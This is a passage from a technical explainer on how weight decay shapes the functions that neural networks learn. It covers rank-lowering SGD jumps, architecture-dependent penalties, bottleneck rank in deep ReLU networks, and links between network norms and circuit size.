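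In matrix completion, training can also end at a minimum that fits the known entries with a higher rank than necessary. Wang and Jacot distinguish these minima from ones whose rank is too low to fit the entries. Making λ small is an easy way to avoid a rank that is too low, because training then fits the data before the penalty has much effect. Too high a rank is harder to avoid; finding the lowest-rank completion is NP-hard in general, so no training method is likely to do it efficiently every time.

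### One-way jumps from high to low rank

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a randomly chosen part of the data, here a single known entry. Wang and Jacot proved that with weight decay, this randomness can move a deep linear network from a high-rank solution to a lower-rank one, but not back.

SGD can lower the rank by chance, when it draws entries from the same column many times in a row. The loss gradient then does not maintain the other columns, and weight decay shrinks them until the matrix has approximately rank one. For the rank to rise again, a singular value near zero would have to grow. The loss gradient on each layer in that direction is proportional to the product of the other L − 1 layers, which for L > 2 is much smaller than the weight itself when all of them are small. Weight decay is proportional to the weight, so it dominates whichever entry SGD draws.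 Wang and Jacot showed that, for a small enough penalty and step size and every r of at least 1, SGD eventually enters the region around the solutions of rank r or less from any starting point and has zero probability of leaving it.

To observe such a jump, they used the matrix

[1, z; ε, 1],

in which only z is unknown. It has rank one when z = 1/ε, so a small ε requires a large missing entry. With three layers and ε = 0.25, they ran SGD with a large step size and strong weight decay, and at various times branched off a copy that continued with small values of both to fit the data. The main run jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Copies from before the jump ended at rank two, and copies from after it recovered the missing entry. With ε = 0.1, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

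In the three-layer experiment, these noise-driven jumps take the network to a rank-one solution with a larger weight norm than the rank-two solution that weight decay alone favors among exact fits. The rank-one completion has z = 4 and a single singular value of 4.25, so its penalty is 4.25^(2/3) ≈ 2.62. The completion with z ≈ 0.5 has rank two and a penalty of only about 1.98. Rank one has the smaller penalty only with five or more layers (1.78 against about 1.95 at L = 5). Wang and Jacot make the related point that how likely SGD is to visit a minimum depends on its rank and not on its loss.

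How much this matters in practice is unclear. Wang and Jacot's lower bound on the probability of a jump is the chance of a long run of lucky draws, and they warn that the waiting time can be "absurdly large". They also found it difficult to construct a problem that SGD solves in reasonable time but gradient descent doesn't. Their proof that jumps always remain possible assumes that SGD draws entries independently, but in practice SGD usually goes through the whole shuffled data set before repeating any example. Since the rank never goes back up, SGD that runs for long enough ends at rank one even if the true matrix has a higher rank, so one would have to stop it at the right time.

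### Same functions, different architectures

The preference for low rank comes from fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. In other linear architectures, weight decay favors other properties. Dai and colleagues compare architectures with a single output, which all compute f(x) = β·x for some list of coefficients β. These architectures can all represent the same functions, but the smallest weight decay penalty needed to represent a given function depends on the architecture.

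With fully connected layers and one output, A is a single row, and its only singular value is its length ‖β‖. The penalty is ‖β‖^(2/L), which increases with ‖β‖ at every depth L, so it ranks functions in the same order whatever the depth. Such a network therefore prefers sparse coefficients no more than ordinary regression with a squared penalty does.

In a diagonal network, each layer before the last multiplies every coordinate by its own weight, and the last layer takes a weighted sum. Each coefficient βᵢ is then a product of L weights that no other coefficient uses. The cheapest way to produce it costs |βᵢ|^(2/L), as for the single number a above, and the total is

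R(β) = |β₁|^(2/L) + |β₂|^(2/L) + ….

With two layers this is the l1 penalty, and with more layers it favors sparse coefficients more strongly.

A convolutional layer, common in image networks, slides one filter across the input. A Fourier transform writes the input as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a convolution multiplies each wave by its own number. So if the filters are as wide as the input and wrap around its edges, a linear convolutional network is a diagonal network acting on the input's Fourier coefficients. The penalty formula is the same, with the Fourier coefficients of β in place of its entries.

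For example, take two functions of four inputs, one with β = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other with β = (½, ½, ½, ½). Both give the output 3 for the input (3, 1, 1, 1), so that training example can't distinguish them. The first uses a single input but all four frequencies equally, and the second uses all four inputs but a single frequency. With four layers, their costs are as follows:

| Architecture | β = (1, 0, 0, 0) | β = (½, ½, ½, ½) |
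|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal | 1 | 2.83 |
| Convolutional | 2.83 | 1 |

So the same penalty on the weights can favor either function or neither.

In residual networks, where some connections skip layers, weight decay doesn't have one fixed preference. Dai and colleagues consider a linear network that adds the outputs of paths of different lengths. Its penalty approaches that of the shortest path alone as the coefficients shrink toward zero, and that of the longest path alone as they grow. This happens because the exponent 2/L makes the penalty on small coefficients lower for short paths and the penalty on large coefficients lower for long paths. Rescaling the targets could therefore change which kind of solution weight decay favors.

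For linear networks whose paths all have the same length and share no weights, Dai and colleagues proved that weight decay can produce the same preference as an lp penalty (a sum of |βᵢ|^p) only if 2/p is a whole number. Weight decay on these networks also cannot produce the preference of the elastic net, a popular penalty in statistics that combines l1 with the Euclidean norm.

### A test on trained image classifiers

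Dai and colleagues caution that nonlinear networks might behave very differently. Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the convolutional result carries over to nonlinear networks. They first extended it to linear convolutional networks with many channels, where the penalty is a sum of Schatten-(2/L) terms, one for each frequency.

This cost treats all frequencies alike, so any preference among them has to come from the data. The simplest case is a single layer, where weight decay multiplies the coefficient that would fit best without a penalty by roughly

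τ / (τ + λ),

where τ is the variance of the training images at that frequency. A frequency with variance 9λ keeps 90% of its coefficient, and one with variance λ/9 keeps only 10%. In natural photographs, most of the variance is at low frequencies, meaning broad areas of light and dark and not fine texture.

Godfrey and colleagues derived three predictions: a network should be most sensitive to the frequencies common in its training images, and this match should become closer with more layers and with stronger weight decay. They measured sensitivity by how much the output changes when a small wave of a given frequency is added to an image. To separate the effect of the data from a built-in preference for low frequencies, they also trained networks on images with the low frequencies removed.

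The predictions held best for ReLU networks with filters as large as the image, which are close to the networks in the theory. On both natural and filtered images, their sensitivity followed the training data more closely as depth increased and, in four-layer networks, as weight decay increased. For VGG networks, a standard design with small filters, the effect of depth was clear on filtered images but not on natural ones.

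Contrary to the theory, networks trained on images with the lowest frequencies filtered out remained sensitive to those frequencies. Leftover sensitivity from the random starting weights doesn't seem to explain this, since many of the networks became more sensitive to low frequencies during training. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that the cause is the ReLUs, the small filters and the pooling layers, which the linear analysis leaves out.

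All three predictions can fail in networks with residual connections. Godfrey and colleagues also found very different sensitivities in networks trained with a contrastive loss, which rewards placing related images close together and spreading the rest apart. That loss may outweigh the penalty.

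## Deep ReLU networks: few directions and low rank

Weight decay penalizes bending in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and it favors low rank in a deep linear network. Most networks used in practice have many layers of ReLUs, and nobody has found an exact formula for their representation cost R. There is a formula when all the ReLUs are in a single layer. For general networks, there are upper and lower bounds on R, which are most informative when the network has many layers.

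### Linear layers before the ReLUs

Take a network with one hidden layer and replace its inner weight matrix W with a product of L − 1 matrices:

f(x) = a · max(0, W_(L−1) ··· W₂W₁x + b) + c.

As in a deep linear network, the added layers change only the minimum weight norm needed to represent each function. Greg Ongie and Rebecca Willett studied such networks in 2022, and Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, work out which functions need a smaller norm when the layers are added.

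For a given W, the cheapest way to build the product is the same as in a deep linear network with L − 1 layers. The representation cost is therefore

R_L(f) = min of [‖a‖² + (L − 1)(σ₁^q + σ₂^q + …)] / L, with q = 2/(L − 1),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W and the minimum is over all one-hidden-layer networks that compute f. The sum over singular values is a power of the Schatten-q quasi-norm, so extra linear layers favor a W of low rank.

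Each row of W holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and that neuron's output changes only along the direction of its row. If W has rank r, all the rows lie in an r-dimensional space, and f depends on the input only through r weighted sums of its coordinates:

f(x) = g(v₁·x, …, v_r·x).

Statisticians call this a multi-index model, or a single-index model if r = 1. For example, a house's predicted price could depend on 20 features only through a size score and a location score, each a weighted sum of the features. The prediction is then a multi-index model with r = 2. The smallest possible r is the index rank of f.

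Parkinson and colleagues prove that a function with index rank r satisfies

R₂(f)^(2/L) ≤ R_L(f) ≤ r^(1−2/L) · R₂(f)^(2/L),

where R₂ is the cost without extra linear layers. They also prove a second lower bound, based on how much f varies on average in each direction, and it follows that R_L(f) approaches r as L grows. So if one function varies in fewer directions than another, it is cheaper once there are enough linear layers, however sharply it bends.

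Their smallest example has three data points. With one choice of numbers, the target is 0 at the origin and 1 at both (12/13, 5/13) and (−12/13, 5/13). Two functions that fit are

- max(0, (12x₁ + 5x₂)/13) + max(0, (−12x₁ + 5x₂)/13), which varies in two directions, and
- (13/12) · |x₁|, which varies in one.

| Layers L | Cost of the two-direction fit | Cost of the one-direction fit |
|---|---|---|
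| 2 | 2 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.47 |
| limit | 2 | 1 |

Without extra linear layers, only the two-direction fit minimizes the weight-decay penalty. Adding a single linear layer is enough to give the one-direction fit a smaller penalty. The same reversal happens with parity, though it may take more layers. For parity on d inputs, the penalty with one hidden layer is on the order of d^(3/2) for a single-direction fit and d for other fits. With enough linear layers, the fit with the smallest penalty is close to a function of one direction.

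In a deep enough network, this preference can also favor a function that varies in too few directions over the true one. Parkinson and colleagues took 32 samples of max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), which has index rank two. They also found a function that varies in only one direction and fits all 32 points by zigzagging steeply between them. Its representation cost with one hidden layer is about 287.5. By the formulas above, the true function has cost 2 at every depth, while the zigzag has cost 287.5^(2/L), which is below 2 from 17 layers on.

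They didn't see this happen in training. They trained networks of up to nine layers on functions of 20 inputs that varied in one, two or five directions, and chose the depth using separate validation data. The networks with linear layers needed fewer examples than those without, and predicted better on inputs from a wider range than the training data. None ended up with too few directions, but many had somewhat too many. When the labels had a little noise, the number was almost always exactly right.

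These results don't extend to networks with several ReLU layers. When Parkinson and colleagues added ReLU layers instead of linear ones, the trained networks didn't depend mainly on a few input directions, and their predictions didn't improve.

### Adding and scaling functions

For ReLU networks of any depth L, Ongie and Parhi establish two rules that R must follow. The first is that it is subadditive:

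R(f + g) ≤ R(f) + R(g).

To prove this, take one network that computes f and another that computes g, both with L layers, and run them in parallel. In the first layer, stack the two weight matrices on top of each other, so that both networks receive the same input. In the middle layers, combine the matrices A and B of the two networks into

[A, 0; 0, B],

which keeps the two computations separate. In the last layer, put the two matrices side by side, which adds the outputs. The combined network computes f + g. Its nonzero weights are just those of the two networks, so its parameter cost is the sum of theirs. If both networks were the cheapest for their function, that sum is R(f) + R(g), and the cheapest network for f + g can't cost more.

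It may cost less if the two computations can share weights. The extreme case is g = f, where a single network with larger weights will do. The cost then follows from the second rule, which concerns scaling:

R(αf) = |α|^(2/L) · R(f).

As with the chain of four weights, multiplying each layer's weights by |α|^(1/L) and adjusting the biases to match turns a network that computes f into one that computes αf. If α is negative, the signs in the last layer also flip. At L = 4, R(2f) is therefore about 1.41 · R(f), not 2 · R(f).

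### Why the cost is not a norm

A norm measures the size of a function, much like length. Doubling the function doubles its norm, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. The second property is called the triangle inequality. For distances, it means that going from one town to another through a third is never shorter than going straight there.

For L > 2, R fails the first requirement because of the exponent 2/L. We can repair this by using

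N(f) = R(f)^(L/2),

which doubles when f doubles. But then the triangle inequality fails. For an example, take two functions with two inputs and two outputs:

f₁(x) = (max(0, x₁), 0) and f₂(x) = (0, max(0, x₂)).

Each costs 1, since one path of weights equal to 1 through the layers is enough. By subadditivity, their sum costs at most 2.

To see that it also costs at least 2, consider what a ReLU network does near a single input. Small changes of the input don't switch any neuron on or off, except on the boundaries between linear pieces. The network is therefore linear there, and its matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, is the product of the weight matrices with the rows of all inactive neurons set to zero. Setting rows to zero can't increase a matrix's squared weights. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, therefore applies the formula for deep linear networks and obtains

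σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + … ≤ R(f),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the Jacobian at any such input. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, f₁ + f₂ returns its input unchanged. Both singular values are 1, so the cost is at least 1 + 1 = 2.

With four layers, N(f₁) = N(f₂) = 1, but N(f₁ + f₂) = 2² = 4. Each function has a cost of 1, but their average has a cost of 2^(1−2/L), which is 1.41 at L = 4 and approaches 2 as L grows. The unit ball, the set of all functions with cost at most 1, is not convex because it contains f₁ and f₂ but not their average. Ongie and Parhi use a similar pair of functions to prove that the unit ball is nonconvex for every L > 2 if the network has at least two inputs and two outputs.

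This matters when several functions fit the data equally well. If the penalty is convex, averaging two minimum-penalty fits gives another, so these fits form one connected family, like the functions between the one-neuron and two-neuron fits to four points. A nonconvex penalty can leave minimum-penalty fits separated by functions with a higher penalty, as with the two rank-one completions of a matrix.

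N is a quasi-norm, meaning that it satisfies a weaker triangle inequality, N(f + g) ≤ 2^(L/2−1) (N(f) + N(g)). The example above attains equality. Ongie and Parhi show that the functions with finite N, including limits of networks, form a quasi-Banach space. This means that, once the free constant is also measured, every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Whether some true norm agrees with N up to a constant factor is an open question.

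### What more layers make possible

Any function with finite cost at depth L also has finite cost at depth L + 1. To add a layer without changing the function, write each output u as max(0, u) − max(0, −u). This doubles the squared weights in the old last layer and adds a new layer with two weights of size 1 per output. Ongie and Parhi conclude that, for D outputs,

R at depth L + 1 ≤ (2L · R at depth L + 2D)/(L + 1).

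The set of finite-cost functions therefore never shrinks as the network gets deeper. With two or more inputs, it grows from depth two to depth three, because it then includes the pyramid from the one-hidden-layer case. Nobody knows whether it grows beyond depth three. Finite networks with three layers can compute every continuous piecewise linear function of up to 11 inputs, and no such function with more inputs is known to need a fourth layer. So in many cases, layers beyond the third may change only which functions have low cost, as in linear networks.

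Along with their N² bound on the width, Ongie and Parhi prove that a solution with the smallest weight decay penalty exists at every depth, which had been an open question. Their proof doesn't describe this solution, but other results do, and the most informative of them concern very deep networks.

### Two ranks for nonlinear functions

In a deep linear network, the cost approaches the rank of the matrix as L grows. Jacot asked what it approaches in a ReLU network and compared that limit with two ways of extending rank to piecewise linear functions.

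The Jacobian rank of a function is the largest rank its Jacobian has at any input. It is the number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly.

The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which f can be written as h(g(x)), where g maps the input to k numbers, h maps those k numbers to the output, and both are continuous and piecewise linear. For example, let s be the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, and let f(x) = (s, |s − 1|). This function has bottleneck rank one, since both outputs depend only on s. Its index rank is two, because s isn't a function of any single weighted sum of the inputs. A function with a single output has bottleneck rank one (or zero if it is constant), however many inputs it depends on. The results for linear layers don't carry over, partly because ReLU layers can compress the input along curved or folded surfaces as well as flat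 ones.

The Jacobian rank can be smaller than the bottleneck rank but never larger. It is smaller for the function that takes two numbers and shrinks the one with the larger absolute value to the absolute value of the other, keeping both signs, so that (3, 1) becomes (1, 1) and (−0.5, 2) becomes (−0.5, 0.5). (The formula in Jacot's paper swaps the two cases, which would make the function discontinuous.) Every output lies on an X formed by the two diagonals. Within each linear piece, the output moves along one arm of the X, so the Jacobian rank is one. But the function leaves every point of the X where it is, so a one-number bottleneck would have to assign a different number to each point of the X. No continuous map can do this, because four arms meet at the center of the X and a point on a line has only two sides, so the bottleneck rank is two.

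Jacot proved that, on a bounded set of inputs,

Jacobian rank ≤ limit of R(f) as L → ∞ ≤ bottleneck rank.

The lower bound follows from the inequality for the singular values of the Jacobian, because σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive σ. For the upper bound, build a network in three parts. The first few layers compute g and the last few compute h. All the layers in between pass on the k numbers unchanged, which costs k per layer if the numbers are positive, since a ReLU doesn't alter them. (A bias can shift them to be positive.) If g and h take up L_g and L_h layers, with total squared weights S_g and S_h, the parameter cost is

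[S_g + S_h + k(L − L_g − L_h)] / L,

which approaches k. Jacot's version of the cost includes the biases, but Ongie and Parhi note that the bounds hold either way.

The two ranks agree for functions that become linear after an invertible change of the inputs and outputs, so the limit is known exactly. For functions like the one with the X, the limit could be anywhere from one to two. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

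### Rank against regularity

The limit leaves out how complicated g and h are. A function that winds back and forth a million times can have the same bottleneck rank as a straight line. At any finite depth the difference still affects the cost, and Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, derives a correction for it:

R(f) ≈ k + ρ(f)/L.

Here k is the limiting cost and ρ(f) measures irregularity. In the linear formula, σ^(2/L) is approximately 1 + (2/L) · ln σ for large L, so each nonzero singular value adds 1 to the rank and 2 ln σ to ρ. There is no exact formula for nonlinear functions, but at every input where the Jacobian has rank k, ρ(f) is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values, so steep functions have a large ρ.

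Depth sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose one function fits the data with k = 1 and ρ = 20, and another with k = 2 and ρ = 2. By this approximation their costs are 1 + 20/L and 2 + 2/L, which are equal at L = 18. A shallower network favors the smoother function of rank two, and a deeper one favors the more irregular function of rank one. If two functions have the same rank, the one with the smaller ρ is cheaper at any large depth. (Jacot's later theory of circuit size takes up the question of what makes g and h complicated.)

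### The bottleneck inside the network

The three-part network in Jacot's proof is only a construction, but networks with a small enough norm have to resemble it. Suppose the parameter cost is at most k + c/L for some constant c, and the Jacobian has rank k at some input. Jacot proves that each weight matrix then lies near a matrix with k singular values equal to 1 and all others zero. More precisely, the squared distances to such matrices, added up over all layers, are at most

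c − 2 ln(σ₁σ₂…σ_k).

This bound doesn't grow with depth. If it is 5, for example, at most 10 layers can have a squared distance of 0.5 or more, whether the network has 50 layers or 500. Almost all layers of a very deep network are therefore close to rank k.

Most layers also carry an approximately k-dimensional representation (the list of numbers passed to the next layer), provided that the output's sensitivity to small changes in the weights grows no faster than in proportion to L. The proof needs this assumption because a small leftover weight can still matter if it multiplies a huge number. Jacot gives an example of a function for which the networks with the smallest weight norm have representations that grow without limit as depth increases. A large learning rate helps to ensure that the assumption holds, because gradient descent with step size η can't settle at a minimum where the loss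 has curvature above 2/η.

Trained networks show the same structure. In 2022, Jacot used weight decay to train a 13-layer network with 100 units per layer on 500 examples of a rank-four function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. The network's middle layers had approximately four-dimensional representations, and the ReLUs in those layers had almost no effect.

The 2023 paper tests a function with a hidden symmetry. The network receives the starting vector of a separate gradient descent process and must predict that process's loss over the following steps. Apart from a little noise, this loss depends only on the vector's position along a certain axis and its distance from that axis. A 25-layer network with weight decay found a two-dimensional representation and mapped vectors that differ only by a rotation around the axis to nearly the same point.

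Jacot therefore interprets low rank as a preference for symmetry. A network whose rank is too high has missed a symmetry of the task. If the rank is too low, the network has learned a symmetry the task doesn't have, which is a serious error if the intended rule depends on a distinction the network has removed.

### When the penalty chooses too low a rank

In a linear network, a function whose rank is too low can't fit the data, so a weak enough penalty avoids it. In a ReLU network, fitting the data doesn't rule out a low rank, because a function of bottleneck rank one can fit any finite data set that doesn't give the same input two different labels. One such function is h(g(x)), where g(x) is the position of x along a direction that gives different inputs different positions, and h traces a path through the required outputs in the corresponding order.

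For a fixed data set, this rank-one function has a penalty of at most 1 + C_N/L, where C_N depends on the N training points but not on L. A true function of rank k has a penalty close to k at large depths. So if k is two or more, the rank-one fit has the smaller penalty once the network is deep enough, and a network at the global minimum of the penalized loss no longer computes the true function. Jacot shows that the second singular value of the network's Jacobian then shrinks exponentially with depth, and that the representation in some hidden layer is close to one-dimensional.

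A classifier with bottleneck rank one passes every input through a single number, which limits how its class regions can meet. A boundary point on a line has one class on its left and another on its right, so the classifier can't have a point where three classes meet, as three countries can on a map. Jacot trained networks to separate four classes in the plane and found such meeting points with two layers but not with nine, with or without weight decay. If the correct regions meet three at a time, a rank-one classifier must misclassify some inputs near the meeting point.

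### When the true rank is the cheapest

The rank-one fit needs larger weights as the amount of data grows. If the N true outputs are scattered throughout a k-dimensional region, the path traced by h has to pass through all of them, and the shortest such path has a length proportional to N^(1−1/k). In two dimensions, four times as many points make the path twice as long.

Now move the input in a straight line from the first training point on the path to the last. The output has to travel the whole path in the meantime, so somewhere the slope is at least the length of the path divided by the distance between the two inputs. A slope of σ costs at least σ^(2/L). With high probability over the choice of training points, the cost of any rank-one fit is therefore at least

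c · N^((2/L)(1−1/k))

for some constant c. The true function costs at most k + C/L however many examples there are, where C depends only on that function. The rank-one fit is more expensive than the true function if

N > ((k + C/L)/c)^(kL/(2k−2)).

The number of examples has to grow exponentially with depth. For k = 2, c = 1 and C = 0, the condition is N > 2^L, or about a thousand examples for 10 layers, a million for 20 and a trillion for 40. The actual values of c and C depend on the task, so these numbers only illustrate the growth.

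Even when the condition holds, it excludes only rank one. This prevents underestimation if the true rank is two, but if the true rank is five, the theorem doesn't rule out that a fit of rank two, three or four might have a lower representation cost. The true function's representation cost also limits how high the rank can go. At the global minimum, the representation cost is at most k + C/L, so in a deep network the Jacobian can't have many more than k large singular values. In a shallow network this limit is weak, and the rank can be too high. Jacot therefore expects the true rank to be recovered at intermediate depths, in a range that widens as the data set grows.

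Gradient descent seems to avoid the problem more often than the theory requires. Jacot did not observe a trained network in either paper that fitted the data with less than the true rank, even at great depth. One explanation is that such fits are irregular, since ρ grows at least like 2(1 − 1/k) · ln N for rank one. But this explanation works only if training finds low-norm solutions and the network isn't too deep for the amount of data. Jacot's other explanation is that these fits lie in narrow, steep valleys of the loss surface, where the output is very sensitive to the weights. Gradient descent with a large step size jumps out of such valleys. This would apply at any large depth, but the proof covers only rank-one fits whose norm isn't too far above the minimum.

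Training can also miss the true rank. On a synthetic task with true rank two, Jacot trained networks of increasing depth with the same weight decay. The rank in the middle layers fell as depth increased, and beyond 25 layers the weights shrank to zero and the network fitted nothing. At smaller depths the rank was often above two. Jacot considers this the less harmful error, because a higher-rank function can approximate a lower-rank one as closely as desired, whereas a lower-rank function can approximate a higher-rank one only by following a path that winds through the whole output region.

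## Is a low-norm function a short program?

Little bending, few directions and low rank are all geometric properties. Many researchers suspect something stronger, that deep learning works because it finds short programs that fit the data. The essay *deep learning as program synthesis* sets out this hypothesis and describes it as widespread at leading AI companies but far from finished. If small weights meant short programs, weight decay would favor a general rule over a list of memorized answers whenever the rule took less code. Nobody has proved this for weight decay on ordinary networks. Two recent theorems come close, but one uses a different penalty and the other a different kind of network.

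### Five meanings of "simple"

Both theorems use notions of simplicity from computer science. A binary circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. The description length of a function f, or Kolmogorov complexity K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A function can be simple in one sense and very complex in another:

| Sense of "simple" | A function that is simple in this sense | Where it is costly |
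|---|---|---|
| Little bending | The average of 1,000 neurons with random directions of length one, on 1,000 inputs | It varies in 1,000 directions, and its description lists a million random numbers |
| Few directions | A zigzag along x₁ through random heights between 0 and 1, at x₁ = 1, 2, …, 1,000,000 | Its total bending is in the hundreds of thousands |
| Low (bottleneck) rank | A random yes or no for each setting of 30 bits | It almost certainly needs over 20 million gates |
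| Small circuit | The pyramid max(0, 1 − \|x₁\| − \|x₂\|) | Its bending cost with one hidden layer is infinite |
| Short description | Scramble the input with a fixed rule, a billion times | Its circuit needs a billion copies of the rule, unless there is a shortcut |

The figure of 20 million gates comes from a counting argument. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) gives an upper bound of (3T²)^T on the number of circuits with T gates. For T = 20 million, this is about 2^(1.00 billion). There are about 2^(1.07 billion) yes-or-no functions of 30 bits, so circuits of that size can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

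The weight norm doesn't match description length either. The function 1,000 · max(0, x) is about as easy to describe as max(0, x), but with one hidden layer it requires a squared weight norm 1,000 times as large. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* gives the similar example of a network whose weights are all 10, which has a larger norm than one whose weights are all 1 but is hardly more complex.

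### Approximating a function with gates

A circuit handles only bits, so it can't compute most real-valued functions exactly. Jacot therefore gives the circuit the binary digits of the input, reads its output as binary digits, and asks how many gates it needs to keep the root-mean-square error below ε. Let C(f, ε) be the smallest such number. The theory sorts functions by how fast it grows:

C(f, ε) ≤ c · ε^(−γ).

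Halving the error doubles this bound if γ = 1 and multiplies it by about a thousand if γ = 10. For a given γ, take the smallest c that works at every ε. Its γ-th root is a measure of the function's size, which doubles when the function doubles. Jacot calls it the HTMC norm, for "harder than Monte Carlo", and proves that when γ > 2,

‖f₁ + … + f_m‖ ≤ c_γ · (‖f₁‖ + … + ‖f_m‖),

where c_γ doesn't depend on the number of functions m. The set of functions with norm at most 1 is then convex up to a constant, because averaging any number of them gives a function with norm at most c_γ.

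To see why γ has to exceed 2, suppose we want to approximate the average of a million functions that each have norm 1. Building a circuit for each function takes a million times as many gates as building one circuit. Monte Carlo methods avoid this by averaging a random sample of the functions. The error falls like 1/√n for a sample of size n, so about 1/ε² functions are enough for error ε, however many there are in total. But if each sampled function needs an accurate circuit of about ε^(−γ) gates, the total is still about ε^(−2) · ε^(−γ) gates.

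Jacot's proof reduces this total by using crude circuits for most of the picks. It starts from a rough approximation and adds corrections, each halving the error, until the error reaches ε. Later corrections are smaller, so they need fewer picks. With γ = 4, each correction needs circuits 16 times as large as the previous one's, but only an eighth as many picks, so the number of gates doubles with each correction. The last correction accounts for about half the total, which is a constant times ε^(−4), as for a single function. With γ = 1, the crude circuits account for most of the gates, and the total is about ε^(−2), much more than the ε^(−1) that a single function needs. Sampling therefore takes about 1/ε² gates in any case, which is negligible only for functions that need more gates than that.

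Language models seem to be well inside this range. Jacot shows that the squared error from learning on N examples shrinks like N^(−2/(2+γ)), apart from logarithmic factors. Measured language model losses have shrunk like N^(−0.095), which would make γ about 19. This estimate is rough because those losses are cross-entropies, not squared errors.

Convexity rules out local minima that are worse than the global one, but it doesn't make small circuits easy to find. Jacot shows that minimizing the HTMC norm together with a smoothness penalty is equivalent, up to constants, to a regression with an l1 penalty, in which every candidate circuit is one term. The number of candidates grows exponentially with circuit size, so the search could still take far too long. The search might be feasible if the target is a sum of many small circuits, because the time would then depend on the size of the largest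 circuit rather than their total size.

### From gates to weights and back

To connect circuits with something gradient descent can train, Jacot turns to residual networks (ResNets), in which each block adds its output to its input. The proposed complexity measure is easiest to understand in a simplified form:

P(θ) = the sum over all weights θᵢ of |θᵢ| · (size of ∂f/∂θᵢ),

where "size" is the root mean square over the inputs. A weight counts for more if it is large and if the output responds strongly to it.

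We can use this measure to estimate how many weights we can delete. Let aᵢ be the contribution of weight i to P. Suppose we keep each weight with probability λᵢ, dividing it by λᵢ so that its average doesn't change, and otherwise set it to zero. To a first approximation, the squared error is at most the sum of the aᵢ²/λᵢ, and the expected number of weights kept is the sum of the λᵢ. For a squared error of ε², this expected number is smallest when λᵢ is proportional to aᵢ, and it is then P²/ε². For example, a network with P = 10 needs only about 10,000 weights for an error of 0.1, even if it started with a billion. We can then translate the smaller network into a small circuit.

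The actual theorem uses a stricter measure, with worst-case bounds in place of the averages. Jacot also translates circuits into ResNets, replacing AND with a minimum and OR with a maximum. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the two translations give the following bounds for any ω > 1:

- If ResNets can reach error ε with complexity ε^(1−ω), circuits can reach it with ε^(−2ω) gates.
- If circuits can reach error ε with ε^(−ω) gates, and f is smooth enough, ResNets can reach it with complexity ε^(1−ω).

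A function with a small circuit therefore has a low ResNet complexity if it is smooth enough, and a function with a low ResNet complexity has a fairly small circuit. But converting from a circuit to a ResNet and back doubles the exponent, so the number of gates can be squared. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing the ResNet complexity guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates.

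Jacot suspects that the full gap appears only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. Earlier work gives a better bound for a chain of smooth steps. For example, if each step has ten inputs and two derivatives, the exponent is 6.5. The best circuits have an exponent of 5 in the worst case, and squaring the number of gates would raise it to 10.

The smoothness condition also affects which functions have low ResNet complexity. A step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, needs almost no gates, because the circuit only has to check the sign of x. But its ResNet complexity grows without limit as the approximation improves. A ResNet has to replace the jump with a ramp, and a ramp of width 0.01 has a slope of 100. In this theory, the complexity is at least as large as the slope if the inputs range over an interval of length one. A rule with a sharp threshold can therefore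 have higher ResNet complexity than a smoother rule that needs more gates.

### How far this is from weight decay

Jacot's measure, P, is a weighted l1 norm, and weight decay doesn't minimize it. But for a single neuron, P nearly agrees with the representation cost. Both terms of P then equal the size of the neuron's output, so P is proportional to |v||w|, as the representation cost is.

With more layers, the simplified measure P and the weight-decay penalty scale differently. For the chain of four positive weights that computes a multiple of max(0, x), P is four times the size of the output, so making the function 16 times steeper multiplies P by 16 but the weight-decay penalty by only 4. With many more layers, the penalty would barely increase. Jacot switched to a different measure for a related reason, since the squared norm in deep fully connected networks behaves like a rank, which isn't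 convex.

It is also unclear whether training finds functions with low ResNet complexity. Jacot leaves this to future work and expects the main difficulty to be proving that gradient descent escapes saddle points. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) discuss the theorem as one possible reason networks generalize, but note that practical optimizers may not minimize this norm.

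Parity shows that training can fail to learn a function even when the function has a small circuit. We can find the parity of 1,000 bits by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 999 XOR gates in ten rounds. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a neural network with a smooth activation can also compute parity with three layers, and that the number of nonzero weights it needs grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

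But gradient descent can't learn parity when it has to discover which of the input bits matter, according to a discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*. The talk behind that post concerned Bayesian learning, an idealized method that weighs all settings of the weights by their prior probability and fit to the data. With a suitable prior, it learns functions with small circuits from few examples. Gradient descent gets no signal from finding only some of the relevant bits, because on random inputs their parity is uncorrelated with the parity of all of them. Networks do learn the task if the training labels also include the result of every match in the tournament, which fits Jacot's expectation that networks can learn a chain of simple circuits when the intermediate steps are correlated with the final output.

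### Why a circuit is not a program

A circuit uses each gate once per input, but a program can run the same instruction many times. Suppose one round of a scrambling rule takes 100 gates. Without a shortcut, a million rounds require a circuit of 100 million gates. The program for a million rounds is only about 20 bits longer than the program for one, because writing down the number of rounds takes about 20 bits.

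A small circuit always has a fairly short description, even though some functions with short descriptions may need enormous circuits. By Jacot's count of circuits, listing the gates of a circuit with T gates takes about T · log₂(3T²) bits, or some 21,500 bits for 1,000 gates. Jacot concludes that searching for the smallest circuit is a worse way to learn than searching for the shortest program mainly when the program's running time is much longer than its length.

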